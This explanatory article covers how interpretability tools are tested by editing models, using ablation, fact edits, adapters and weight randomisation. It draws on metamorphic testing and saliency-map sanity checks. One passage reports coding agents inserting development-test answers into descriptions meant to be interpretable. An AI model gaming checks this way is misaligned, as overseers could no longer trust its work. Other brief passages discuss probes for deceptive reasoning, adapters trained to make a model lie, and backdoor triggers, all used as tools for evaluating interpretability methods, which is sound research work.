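# Testing interpretability tools by editing the model: do their findings follow a known change?

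## What is being tested when a model is edited to check an interpretability tool?

An interpretability tool takes a neural network, and usually some inputs to it, and returns a statement about the network's inner workings, called the tool's report. The report may be a score for each input, a diagram of the parts that carry out a task, a list of concepts or a sentence in English. Developers have begun to rely on such reports. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour and to catch it during training and deployment. A wrong report could lead developers to trust a model they should suspect, and there is usually no known right answer to check the report against.

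One way to test an interpretability tool is to edit the model, which means deliberately changing it in a way whose effect is at least partly known, and then run the tool again. If an engineer removes the part of a model that handles a certain task, the tool's report on that task should change, and its report on unrelated tasks should stay the same.

### What there is to edit

Most language models are transformers, networks that pass small units of text, called tokens, through a stack of layers. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. A large model has billions of them. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. An edit can change either the weights or the activations.

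At each token the activations include a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream as a running sum. For a model with two layers, leaving out a rescaling step, it comes to

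h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where h₀ encodes the input, the a's are the outputs of the attention modules and the m's those of the MLPs. This makes editing convenient, since a researcher can delete one term or add another. The terms are not independent, though. The model computes m₁, a₂ and m₂ from a stream that already contains a₁, so deleting a₁ changes them too.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of examples, and it can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a variant that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction to it, so the model uses W + BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16 (the width of B and the height of A), the correction holds 131,072, less than one per cent as many. This correction,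 called an adapter, also suits testing because removing it restores the original model exactly.

Experimenters mostly use four kinds of edit. Ablation switches off a component by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many inputs. Fact editing changes a limited set of weights so that the model gives a new answer to one factual question, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and aims to leave the rest of the model's knowledge unchanged. Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations h while the model runs, turning h into h + αv, where α sets the strength, and leaves the weights unchanged. Barez and colleagues mention a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests. Narrow fine-tuning trains a model on examples of a single behaviour, such as flattering any user who mentions a certain city, until the model learns it.

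### What the tools return

Feature attribution scores each input, such as a word or a pixel, by its influence on the output. The simplest version uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes. SHAP and LIME are popular alternatives. For images, the scores form a saliency map, a picture that highlights the influential regions.

Other tools analyse activations. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to predict some property from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but Barez and colleagues caution that probing in general does not show that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder does not require the researcher to choose a property in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from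 a dictionary of thousands of directions, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. Practitioners call these directions features, although in feature attribution the word means the model's inputs.

Circuit discovery identifies the components, and the connections between them, that together account for a behaviour. The logit lens applies the model's final step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which shows the words the model would favour if it stopped there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a more recent tool of this kind, the J++ lens. It refines an earlier method for reading out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers, mostly by discarding clusters of activations that give poor readouts.

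A verbaliser is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to turn an activation into a description and a second to turn the description back into an activation, and reward the pair when the rebuilt activation resembles the original. The descriptions grew more informative over training. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward the descriptions for being faithful. A fluent description can be wrong in ways a reader cannot notice.

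### Testing without the right answer

Software engineers faced this difficulty much earlier. They use the term "test oracle" for a source of correct answers for checking a program's output (the term is unrelated to the interpretability tools named Activation Oracles). Elaine Weyuker pointed out in 1982 that many programs have no practical oracle. For example, checking the answer of a program that finds the shortest route through a large network could mean listing every possible route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the network.

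In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to test a program even when its output is hard to verify. The tester runs the program again on an altered input, chosen so that the two outputs must have a known relation. For example, if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from a to c equals the shortest distance from c to a. In one of their examples, a faulty program gives a distance of 34, which would be hard to verify on a large map. Running the query backwards, along with queries for two stretches of the route, exposes the fault. Another faulty program returns the correct solution (0, 0, 1/3) for a system of three linear equations, so checking that answer by substitution would not reveal the fault. But when two of the equations are swapped, which cannot change the solution, the program reports that there is none.

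*Metamorphic Testing*, a 2018 review by Chen, Kuo and colleagues, defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the target function over two or more inputs and their outputs. According to the review, a single simple relation uncovered more than 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers. Relations need not be mathematical. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example that replacing a word with a synonym should not change whether a program classifies a sentence as positive or negative. A program that breaks a necessary property is faulty, but one that satisfies it may be faulty too. For example, a route-finder that answered 34 to every query would always pass the backwards test.

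Interpretability tools are programs of this kind. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that run interpretability experiments on their own, notes that the findings often lack clear ground-truth explanations. In *One Step Further* (ISSTA 2022), Fan, Wei and colleagues applied metamorphic testing to seven tools that draw saliency maps for image classifiers. Each starting image had a known region of interest, either a box around an object or a planted pattern (a backdoor trigger) that sets off a particular response in the classifier. They then inserted another object, deleted one, or simplified the background, leaving the main object intact, and required the map to stay where it was. Grad-CAM was the most reliable of the seven tools across 877,324 altered images.

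That relation is not enough on its own, because a tool that highlighted the centre of every picture would satisfy it, much like the route-finder that always answers 34. An inserted object may also change what the classifier relies on even when its answer stays the same. For example, a network that recognised a boat by its hull might begin to rely on a newly added oar. The map should then move, but the test would count the move as a failure.

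*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) compares explanations across different models as well as across altered inputs. Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models on each of two datasets, Californian house prices and red wine quality, and kept those whose error was within 15 per cent of the best. This left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. One of their five metamorphic relations applies to pairs of models for which the tool picks out different top inputs. Each model should react more strongly to its own top input than the other model does. With SHAP, 76 per cent of such cases on the housing data and 66 per cent on the wine data violated this relation, and Spieker and colleagues suggest that many of the differences between explanations came from the tool and not from the models. On the wine data, LIME gave practically every model the same top input,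 and they could not tell whether that input really dominated in all 27 models or LIME had hidden real differences. They had no known difference between the models to check against. Reducing one model's dependence on the shared top input and running LIME again would help settle the question.

### Changing the model instead of the input

A tool's report depends on a model and an input, and a tester can alter either one. Some years before the ISSTA work, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) randomised the model's parameters and found that some widely used saliency methods did not depend on them.

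The smallest useful case is a model with two weights, f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂, and a tool that reports the gradient. The report is (3, 2), meaning that raising x₁ by one raises the output by three and raising x₂ by one raises it by two. If we set the first weight to zero, the model becomes 2x₂ and the report must change to (0, 2). The first score must fall to zero because the edited model doesn't use x₁, and the second must stay at two because its weight hasn't changed. Here x₁ is the affected item and x₂ is the unaffected one. A tool tracks the edit if its report changes in the right direction on the affected items and does not change on the unaffected ones.

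It is easy to build a plausible tool that fails. Suppose a tool scores each input by its correlation with the model's output over a dataset in which x₁ and x₂ have the same spread and correlate with each other at 0.8. Before the edit, x₁ scores 0.97 and x₂ scores 0.93. After the edit, x₁ still scores 0.80, only because it is correlated with x₂, and x₂ rises to 1.00 even though its weight is unchanged. The scores depend on the data as well as the model. Someone who tested the tool only on the original model would have found both scores reasonable.

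The tester must also account for how the tool's scores are scaled. Spieker and colleagues, for instance, rescale each explanation so that its largest score is 1. On that scale, a correct gradient tool's scores go from (1, 0.67) to (0, 1) after the edit. The second score rises because of the rescaling, and a careless tester would record that rise as an error.

Editing a model is most useful when the right scores can't be read off its formula, as they can with two weights. Suppose h is a large network that no one understands. A tester builds f(x) = h(x) + 3x₁, runs the tool, deletes the added term and runs the tool again. The gradient of f is the gradient of h with 3 added to its first entry. So if the tool scores inputs by their gradients, the score for x₁ must drop by exactly 3 at every input and every other score must stay the same, whatever h computes. The tester knows the difference between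 the two right answers without knowing either of them. This is a metamorphic relation in which the altered input is the model itself. Like other metamorphic tests, it misses errors that are the same in both runs, so a tool that added 5 to every true score would pass.

The effects of editing a real language model can seldom be calculated this exactly. Changing an earlier layer also affects later ones, and a new fact may have consequences for other facts. The tester can typically say which items the edit should affect and whether their scores should rise or fall, but only roughly by how much.

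### Confirming a claim and grading a tool

Researchers already edit models often, but mostly to check individual findings rather than to test the tool that produced them. Suppose a circuit-discovery tool identifies one attention head (a unit within an attention module) as necessary for a task. A researcher ablates that head, sees the model fail at the task, and accepts the finding. Barez and colleagues recommend the same step when a probe seems to detect deceptive reasoning, because a targeted intervention can help show whether the detection is a false alarm. In both cases, the researcher edits the model after the tool has produced its finding, then uses the model's behaviour to judge that one finding about that one model.

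To test an interpretability tool, the tester first edits a model, then runs the tool on the original and edited versions and compares the two reports. The model's behaviour matters mainly as confirmation that the edit worked. Because the test is meant to judge the tool, and one edit gives only weak support for a verdict, the tester needs many edits of different kinds before trusting the tool on a model that nobody has edited.

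Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at the other. A researcher might ablate one of ten attention heads listed by a tool and find it necessary, while the tool is wrong about the other nine. Even for a single claim, the result can depend on the kind of check. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents use sparse autoencoders to find features for target concepts across 20 tasks. The agents came close to the expert baseline at separating the concepts from contrasting controls, but scored well below it at steering the model's text with the features they found. Those scores measure how well the agents did research with the autoencoders. Testing the autoencoders themselves would require another experiment, in which researchers change how the model handles a concept and check whether the features change to match.

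Grading interpretability tools is more pressing when AI systems write them, because an agent can fit a tool to the checks it has seen. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents design models that another AI could interpret from a printed description. Some of the descriptions just contained the answers to the development tests.

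## How should a tool's report change, and what should stay the same, after an edit?

A tool T returns a report T(M, x) on a model M and an item x, which may be an input, a fact or a component. An edit e changes M into e(M), and the test compares T(M, x) with T(e(M), x). The tool must stay the same in both runs, or the tester cannot tell whether a difference comes from the model or the tool. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which presents a feature-attribution method, states explicitly that a fair comparison of two models uses one shared explanation setup. For a tool that needs training, such as a sparse autoencoder, the simplest choice is a frozen tool, which the tester applies unchanged to the edited model. A refitted tool, trained afresh on the edited model, can introduce differences of its own.

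The tester also needs a measure d of the distance between two reports, and a threshold τ above which a difference counts as a change. If the reports are scores, d can be the size of the difference, and τ should exceed the random variation in reports on an unedited model. Reports written as sentences are harder to compare, because an automatic measure may treat two sentences with the same meaning as different. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models and used an automatic similarity score to compare free-form answers. When they checked a sample of the apparent failures by hand, they found that 31 per cent of the false alarms in question answering arose because the score failed to match two answers that both meant "unknown".

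### Relations for a single edit

Suppose an engineer edits a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and a tool scores how strongly the model links each landmark to Paris. Let A be the set of affected items, here the Eiffel Tower, and U the set of unaffected ones, such as the Louvre. The report must change on the affected items:

d(T(M, x), T(e(M), x)) > τ for every x in A

It must not change on the unaffected ones:

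d(T(M, x), T(e(M), x)) ≤ τ for every x in U

A standard tool's report can stay the same on an item that the edit affects. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) discusses the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on, so its gradient at x = 2 is zero. We can turn this example into an edit by putting a weight w on x, so that f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − wx), and changing w from 1 to 0. The output at x = 2 falls from 1 to 0 and the model no longer uses x at all, but the gradient there is zero both before and after, so a tool that reports gradients doesn't detect the edit. The paper proposes a different method, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one and multiplies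 the average by the distance between them. With a baseline of 0, its score for x drops from 1 to 0, as it should.

A report can also change in the wrong direction. Let s(x) be +1 where the score should rise and −1 where it should fall. Then

s(x) · [T(e(M), x) − T(M, x)] > 0 for every x in A

After the edit, the Eiffel Tower's score for Paris should fall. A tool with its sign reversed would break this relation, because its scores would change on the right items but in the wrong direction. If the report is a sentence, it should now mention Rome, and a switch from Paris to Berlin does not count. Ordinary software testing also uses relations of this kind. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) separates invariance relations, where the text keeps its meaning and the prediction must stay the same, from directional relations, where the meaning changes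 and the prediction must change accordingly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a database query that matches any of several conditions. If the tester removes one condition, the new results must be a subset of the old ones.

Undoing the edit should restore the first report:

d(T(M, x), T(e⁻¹(e(M)), x)) ≤ τ for every x

Removing a LoRA adapter or restoring a saved copy of the weights undoes an edit exactly, so the tool's report should return to the original. Fine-tuning the model again to move the Eiffel Tower back to Paris may restore the original answers but leave the weights different, so a different report may be correct. When the edit is undone exactly, a frozen tool with no randomness passes automatically, because it receives the same model and input as before the edit. If it fails, something has survived from the edited run, such as stored activations or an AI agent's notes.

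### Combining two edits

Two edits e₁ and e₂ are separate if neither alters the effect of the other. When both are in place, the report on an item that only e₁ affects should match the report after e₁ alone, and the same holds for e₂:

T(e₂(e₁(M)), x) ≈ T(e₁(M), x) if only e₁ affects x

T(e₂(e₁(M)), x) ≈ T(e₂(M), x) if only e₂ affects x

Here ≈ means the distance is at most τ. A tool that sums up a model's unusual beliefs in one sentence could pass each test with a single edit and fail the combined one. Its sentence might mention Rome after the Eiffel Tower edit, and Mozart's birthday after an edit that gives the model a false date for it, but mention only Rome after both edits.

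If two edits affect the same score, their effects should add up. This follows from a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call linearity, which says that when a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions must be the same weighted sum of their attributions. Suppose a tester adds the terms 3x₁ and 2x₁ to a network. Deleting only the first should lower the gradient score for x₁ by 3, deleting only the second should lower it by 2, and deleting both should lower it by 5.

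Edits to a real network often interact, however. Two attention heads may do the same job, so ablating either one alone changes nothing, but ablating both destroys the ability. A correct report would then show no loss for either head alone and a large loss for the pair. Asiaee (2026) found such interactions in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* when replacing a network's hidden units with constants. Constants chosen separately for each unit worked less well together than constants chosen jointly.

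The order of the edits can also matter. Doubling a weight of 3 and then adding 1 gives 7, while adding 1 first gives 8. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) recovers transformations of linear networks for which the final weights depend on the order in which the transformations are applied. Before using the combination relation, a tester should check from the model's outputs that the two edits are separate.

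### Rewrites that leave the function the same

Some edits change a model's weights without changing any of its outputs. For example, a neuron may sum its weighted inputs and a bias, apply ReLU, and pass the result through an outgoing weight. Doubling the incoming weights and the bias doubles the neuron's activation, because ReLU(2z) = 2 · ReLU(z). Halving the outgoing weight cancels the increase.

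Suppose neuron P has an activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 4, so it contributes 12 to the output. Neuron Q has an activation of 5 and an outgoing weight of 1, so it contributes 5. A tool that ranks neurons by raw activation puts Q first. After the rewrite, P has an activation of 6 and an outgoing weight of 2. P still contributes 12 and the function has not changed, but the tool now puts P first. A tool that ranked neurons by activation times outgoing weight would put P first both times.

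If r is a rewrite, so that r(M) gives the same output as M on every input, the relation is

d(T(M, x), T(r(M), x)) ≤ τ for every x

For feature attribution, Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance and point out that two well-known methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate it. Both methods pass scores back through the layers using finite differences instead of gradients. The chain rule makes gradients independent of how a function is split into steps, but it does not hold in general for finite differences.

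Asiaee tested the ReLU case on a small image classifier with 256 units in its last hidden layer. He rescaled each unit by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, adjusted the outgoing weights to compensate, and confirmed that the outputs stayed the same to within 0.00001. He selected half the units by how much their activations varied, once before the rescaling and once after. The overlap between the two selections (the units in both, divided by the units in either) averaged 0.35, about what two random selections would give. When he instead selected units by their variance multiplied by the squared size of their outgoing weights, the two selections were identical every time.

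Attention heads allow a similar rewrite. A head computes its attention weights by multiplying numbers called queries and keys, so scaling the queries by c and the keys by 1/c leaves the head's output unchanged. It does change the gradients with respect to the model's weights, which engineers use to rank heads by importance. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) rescaled heads this way, and made a similar change elsewhere in the head, in 66 comparisons on text classifiers. In the median case, only one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three. Kim also proves that, as long as the gradients are not zero, the right scales can produce any ranking. In one classifier of film reviews, the rankings before and after the rewrite differed on four of the 22 heads to remove. Removing one set left an accuracy of 50.9 per cent, close to guessing, while removing the other left 94.8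 per cent. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating them gave the same top three in all 66 comparisons. Gradients with respect to the input, as used in feature attribution, do not change under these rewrites.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists several other rewrites, including reordering the neurons in a layer, adding neurons with outgoing weights of zero, and duplicating a neuron while halving the outgoing weights of both copies. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) adds reordering attention heads. After a reordering, head 3 may have become head 7, so the tester must translate the names before comparing reports.

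Some rewrites that should leave a transformer's outputs unchanged still alter them. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes that a general change of coordinates is exact inside attention heads but only approximate for larger blocks, because the rescaling step and the MLP's activation function depend on the coordinates. Kim therefore compares the outputs of the original and rewritten models before computing any gradient, and treats the test as invalid if they differ.

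### Scoring five tools

The relations for affected and unaffected items combine into a single number, the tracking score:

tracking score = (share of affected items whose report changes) − (share of unaffected items whose report changes)

It runs from −1 to 1. The invented figures below show five tools after an edit with 40 affected and 40 unaffected items.

| Tool | Affected items changed | Unaffected items changed | Tracking score | Relation that exposes it |
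|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its report | 0 | 0 | 0 | Change on affected items |
| Describes only the input | 0 | 0 | 0 | Change on affected items |
| Changes after any disturbance | 36 | 35 | 0.025 | No change on unaffected items |
| Reads only the model's answers | 38 | 1 | 0.925 | None |
| Tracks the edit | 32 | 3 | 0.725 | None, apart from occasional errors |

A tool that never changes its report satisfies every relation that requires the report to stay the same, whether on unaffected items, after an undo or after a rewrite. A tool that describes only the input also satisfies these relations, such as a verbaliser that writes a plausible description of how any model might process a given sentence. This second tool is harder to spot because its reports vary between inputs and may sound sensible. Both tools fail when the tester requires the report to change on affected items.

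The tool whose report changes after any disturbance would look excellent if a tester checked only affected items, since its report changes on 36 out of 40. Checking unaffected items reveals the problem, because its report changes on 35 of those as well. It would probably also fail a test of whether its report changes in the right direction, because its changes don't depend on the content of the edit.

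The answer-reading tool passes every check and outscores the tool that tracks the change, though it uses no information about the inside of the model. Its report depends only on the model's answers, and the affected items in this test are ones where the edit was meant to change the answer. When the edit works, the answer changes and the report changes with it, in the right direction. Undoing the edit restores both the answer and the report. Two separate edits change two sets of answers, and the report changes to match each set. A rewrite leaves every answer the same, so the report stays the same too. To show that the tool reads only answers, a tester needs an edit that changes the model's reason for an answer but keeps the answer the same.

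The tracking score doesn't show how many false alarms a tool raises. A tool whose report changes on 20 affected items and no unaffected ones scores 0.5, and so does one whose report changes on 40 affected and 20 unaffected ones, even though the second raises a false alarm on half of the unaffected items. The score ignores direction too, so a tool that tracks the edit perfectly but with the sign reversed would score 1. Testers should therefore publish both counts and the share of changes in the right direction. The score also treats an edit as either present or absent, whereas many edits can vary in strength.

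### What a pass proves

If a tool other than an answer-reader passes the test, its report depends on the model and changes with the property that the tester edited. The report may still misidentify that property.

Suppose a probe is labeled "the model is lying" but responds to any false statement, including an honest mistake. Experimenters train an adapter that makes the model lie about 40 facts. The probe's score rises on those 40 facts and stays the same on 40 others. The score falls back when the experimenters remove the adapter, a second adapter with other lies has its own separate effect, and rewriting the attention heads makes no difference. The probe satisfies every relation because every edit that added lies also added false statements. Teaching the model a wrong date would reveal the error, because the probe would report a lie, but only a tester who had thought of this confusion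 would include that edit.

Suppose g is any fixed renaming of reports that gives different reports different names. The renamed reports before and after the edit, g(T(M, x)) and g(T(e(M), x)), are equal exactly when the original reports, T(M, x) and T(e(M), x), are equal. A relation that checks only whether two reports are equal therefore cannot detect the renaming. A directional relation can detect it only if the expected direction refers to the names themselves.

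Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient, as in other metamorphic testing. According to Chen and colleagues, even a complete set of relations might not amount to a test oracle. Cho and colleagues, who had the correct answer for each original input, found that in about 27 per cent of their tests the relation held even though the model's original answer was wrong. A model that gets a question wrong will often get the altered question wrong in the same way. Similarly, Kim's remedy for unstable rankings makes both versions of a network select the same heads, but removing those heads can still harm accuracy.

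A varied set of relations detects faults much better than a single one. Chen and colleagues describe a study of six conventional programs in which three to six different relations, on average, were enough to reveal at least 90 per cent of the faults that an oracle could detect. The study gives no comparable figure for interpretability tools.

One known answer can also show that other answers are correct. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a program provably satisfies f(kx) = k · f(x) for every nonzero whole number k. If its output for x = 2 is correct, its outputs for 4, 6 and 8 must be correct too. The equivalent for an interpretability tool would be one model whose right report is known, plus a proof that the tool's report always changes by the right amount. One run on the model 3x₁ + 2x₂ would then show that the tool that adds 5 to every score is wrong. For most tools nobody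 has such a proof, so a correct report on one small model is little evidence that the tool's report on a large one is correct.

### When the expectation is wrong

Cho and colleagues write a metamorphic relation as an if-then statement: if the inputs are related in a certain way, the outputs must be too. For an edited model, the "if" part is that the edit did what the tester intended and nothing else, so a failure counts against the tool only when that is true.

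An apparent failure is often a false alarm. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 by hand, and 62 per cent were real faults. The most common cause of a false alarm was a transformation that changed the text too much or too little. One that was meant to add a harmless typing error turned "capital" into "apitpul", which could reasonably change the answer. A fact edit can also change too little, by failing to take hold, or too much, by altering neighbouring facts. Some neighbouring facts should change, however. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, its country should become Italy, and a tester who listed the country as unaffected would wrongly penalise a tool that reported the change.

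The tester may also misjudge what the program is supposed to compute. Chen and colleagues describe tests of a classifier that labels each case by its nearest neighbours. Users expected the order of the class labels not to matter, but in this algorithm it can matter, so a correct program failed the test. Similarly, Cho and colleagues note that replacing "great" with its near-synonym "superb" may raise a sentiment score.

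Testers are most likely to expect the wrong report when an edit rewrites the network's computation without changing its output. Suppose neuron P contributes 12 to the output. If a tester duplicates it and halves the outgoing weights of both copies, ablating one copy removes only 6. A tool that scores neurons by ablation should report 6 for each copy, and the tester should compare their sum with the original score. Two networks can also compute (x₁ + x₂)² in different ways. One might add the inputs before squaring, while the other computes x₁², 2x₁x₂ and x₂² separately and then adds them. A feature-attribution tool should give the same report for both networks, but a circuit-discovery tool should give different reports because its purpose is to show how each network reaches its output.

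A rule can have exceptions even if it seems true almost by definition. Spieker and colleagues required that changing an input with a score near zero should barely affect the prediction or the explanation. On average, this rule failed for 26 to 33 per cent of such inputs. The researchers caution that these failures don't necessarily make the explanations wrong, because every input may matter somewhat, and an input that ranks low overall may interact with others in particular cases.

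Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no empirical test they could think of could separate the effects of unnatural data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method. Testers who edit the model still face this problem, but they can check the model's behavior separately by looking at its outputs before running the tool. They should also list the affected and unaffected items in advance. An item found to be on the wrong list should be removed whether the tool passed or failed on it, because removing only the failures would inflate the tool's score.

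## Do tools notice when a model's weights are randomised?

Randomising the weights is the crudest edit a tester can make. It destroys everything a network learned in training, so a tool's findings about what the network learned should change drastically. If the findings look the same afterwards, they must depend on something else, such as the input or the network's architecture.

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists comparable results for saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, and adds a small demonstration. In the demonstration, the researchers gave BERT, a language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences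 from film reviews through it. Some directions in the activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this with some success. A correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives. A fairer test compares a probe on the trained network with the same probe on a randomised one. In standard analyses this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

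### Three ways to destroy what a network learned

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* made this kind of comparison a standard test for image classifiers. In cascading randomisation, the researchers gave the top layer random weights, redrew the saliency map for the same picture, and repeated this down the network until no trained layer remained. This took 17 steps on Inception v3, a photograph classifier. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. This shows which layers a map depends on.

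The third test changes the training data. The researchers shuffled the labels, so that a picture of a shoe might carry the label "shirt", and trained a new network until it got more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels right. Such a network can only memorise, and it does no better than guessing on new pictures. If a map looks the same for this network and for one trained on the true labels, it cannot explain how pictures relate to labels.

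All three tests measure how similar two maps are. Spearman's rank correlation ranks each map's pixels by score and measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 to 1. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch and gives 1 if they are identical.

The result can depend on whether the tester keeps the signs of the scores. Suppose four pixels score 4, −3, 2 and −1 before the edit, and 4, 3, −2 and −1 after it. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 1 if the tester ignores the signs and 0.2 if the tester keeps them.

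### Which maps changed

The plain gradient passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It works like the gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU, which produces crisp, attractive pictures. Those pictures barely changed however much of the network the researchers randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed. The maps from the two methods that failed looked much like the output of a classical edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

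Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several blocks of Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when signs were ignored. With signs included, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline remains because the method multiplies gradients by each pixel's distance from the baseline, which for pictures is usually a black image. A black pixel therefore scores zero in every network, trained or random, and the shape of a bright object on a dark background shows through. Those zeros are correct, since a pixel that equals its baseline cannot have contributed anything, but a viewer may mistake the outline for something the network learned.

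Training a network on shuffled labels had similar effects to randomising its weights. The gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant for a network that had only memorised the shuffled labels.

### Would a person notice?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) moved from destroying a model completely to testing faults that an engineer might meet in practice. They ran the cascading test on another photograph classifier, VGG-16, to simulate weights being reset by accident. The outputs of guided backpropagation and several related methods again barely changed when the higher layers were randomised. They also trained classifiers with two kinds of fault in the data.

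For the first fault, Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then distinguished sky from bamboo with 97 per cent accuracy in pictures without an animal, which confirms that the edit worked. The 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on SSIM against a mask of the background, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps identify the fault. But they had weighted that mask by each method's own map of the background without the animal, so a high score partly reflects the similarity between two maps from the same method. Against an unweighted mask, two variants of the gradient scored below 0.08 and the other methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70.

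For the second fault, they flipped 10 per cent of the training labels. They compared the map for each mislabelled picture with the map for the same picture from a network trained on its correct label. SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, including the plain gradient, which passes the randomisation test. The network itself may partly explain this similarity. It reached 93.2 per cent accuracy on its training set. If accuracy was measured against the flipped labels, and most of the errors were on the mislabelled pictures, the network had learned only about a third of the wrong labels, so many of the maps would not be expected to change much.

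Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling classifiers of dog breeds. Each person saw pictures, the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the picture) and integrated gradients, the median ratings were:

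| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on flipped labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The participants firmly rejected the model with flipped labels and one with a randomised top layer, but because the predictions were wrong; they seldom mentioned the maps. With misleading backgrounds, most said that the map did not highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended the model. Dog breeds are familiar, so wrong answers were easy to spot, and Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely more on the maps in a field they don't know. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) considers a harder case, in which an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray and doesn't know that the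 tag matters.

### The dispute over the test

Failing the randomisation test counts against a tool only if randomising the weights would have changed the correct map. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that on common image collections it might not. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, as a trained one does. Both maps would then highlight the digit, and both would be right. The choice of task affects both the trained model and the test pictures, so it can make the maps similar for reasons unrelated to the tool.

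They therefore built tasks in which the correct map is known and should differ from a random network's. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both pictures for a random one. Guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient on all these tasks.

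Yona and Greenfeld present example maps rather than similarity scores, and their evidence does not overturn the earlier observation. On an ordinary photograph classifier, a person looking at a guided backpropagation map still cannot tell whether the upper layers are trained. The new tasks show that the method does not always fail in this way, so one failure is a poor reason to discard it everywhere. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map that does not depend on the model is useless for debugging. They worry that, once the task is chosen carefully, most methods will pass and the test will no longer separate good methods from bad.

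The results also depend on the type of data. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) applied cascading randomisation to Inception and to a BERT model that judges film reviews. On images, integrated gradients maps kept much of their original pattern, but their similarity to the original maps (SSIM) fell by almost half when the multiplication by the input was left out. On text, the maps became dissimilar after randomisation with or without that multiplication. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and integrated gradients adds up the scores of these numbers to score the word. Positive and negative scores tend to cancel, so the input's pattern isn't visible in the map.

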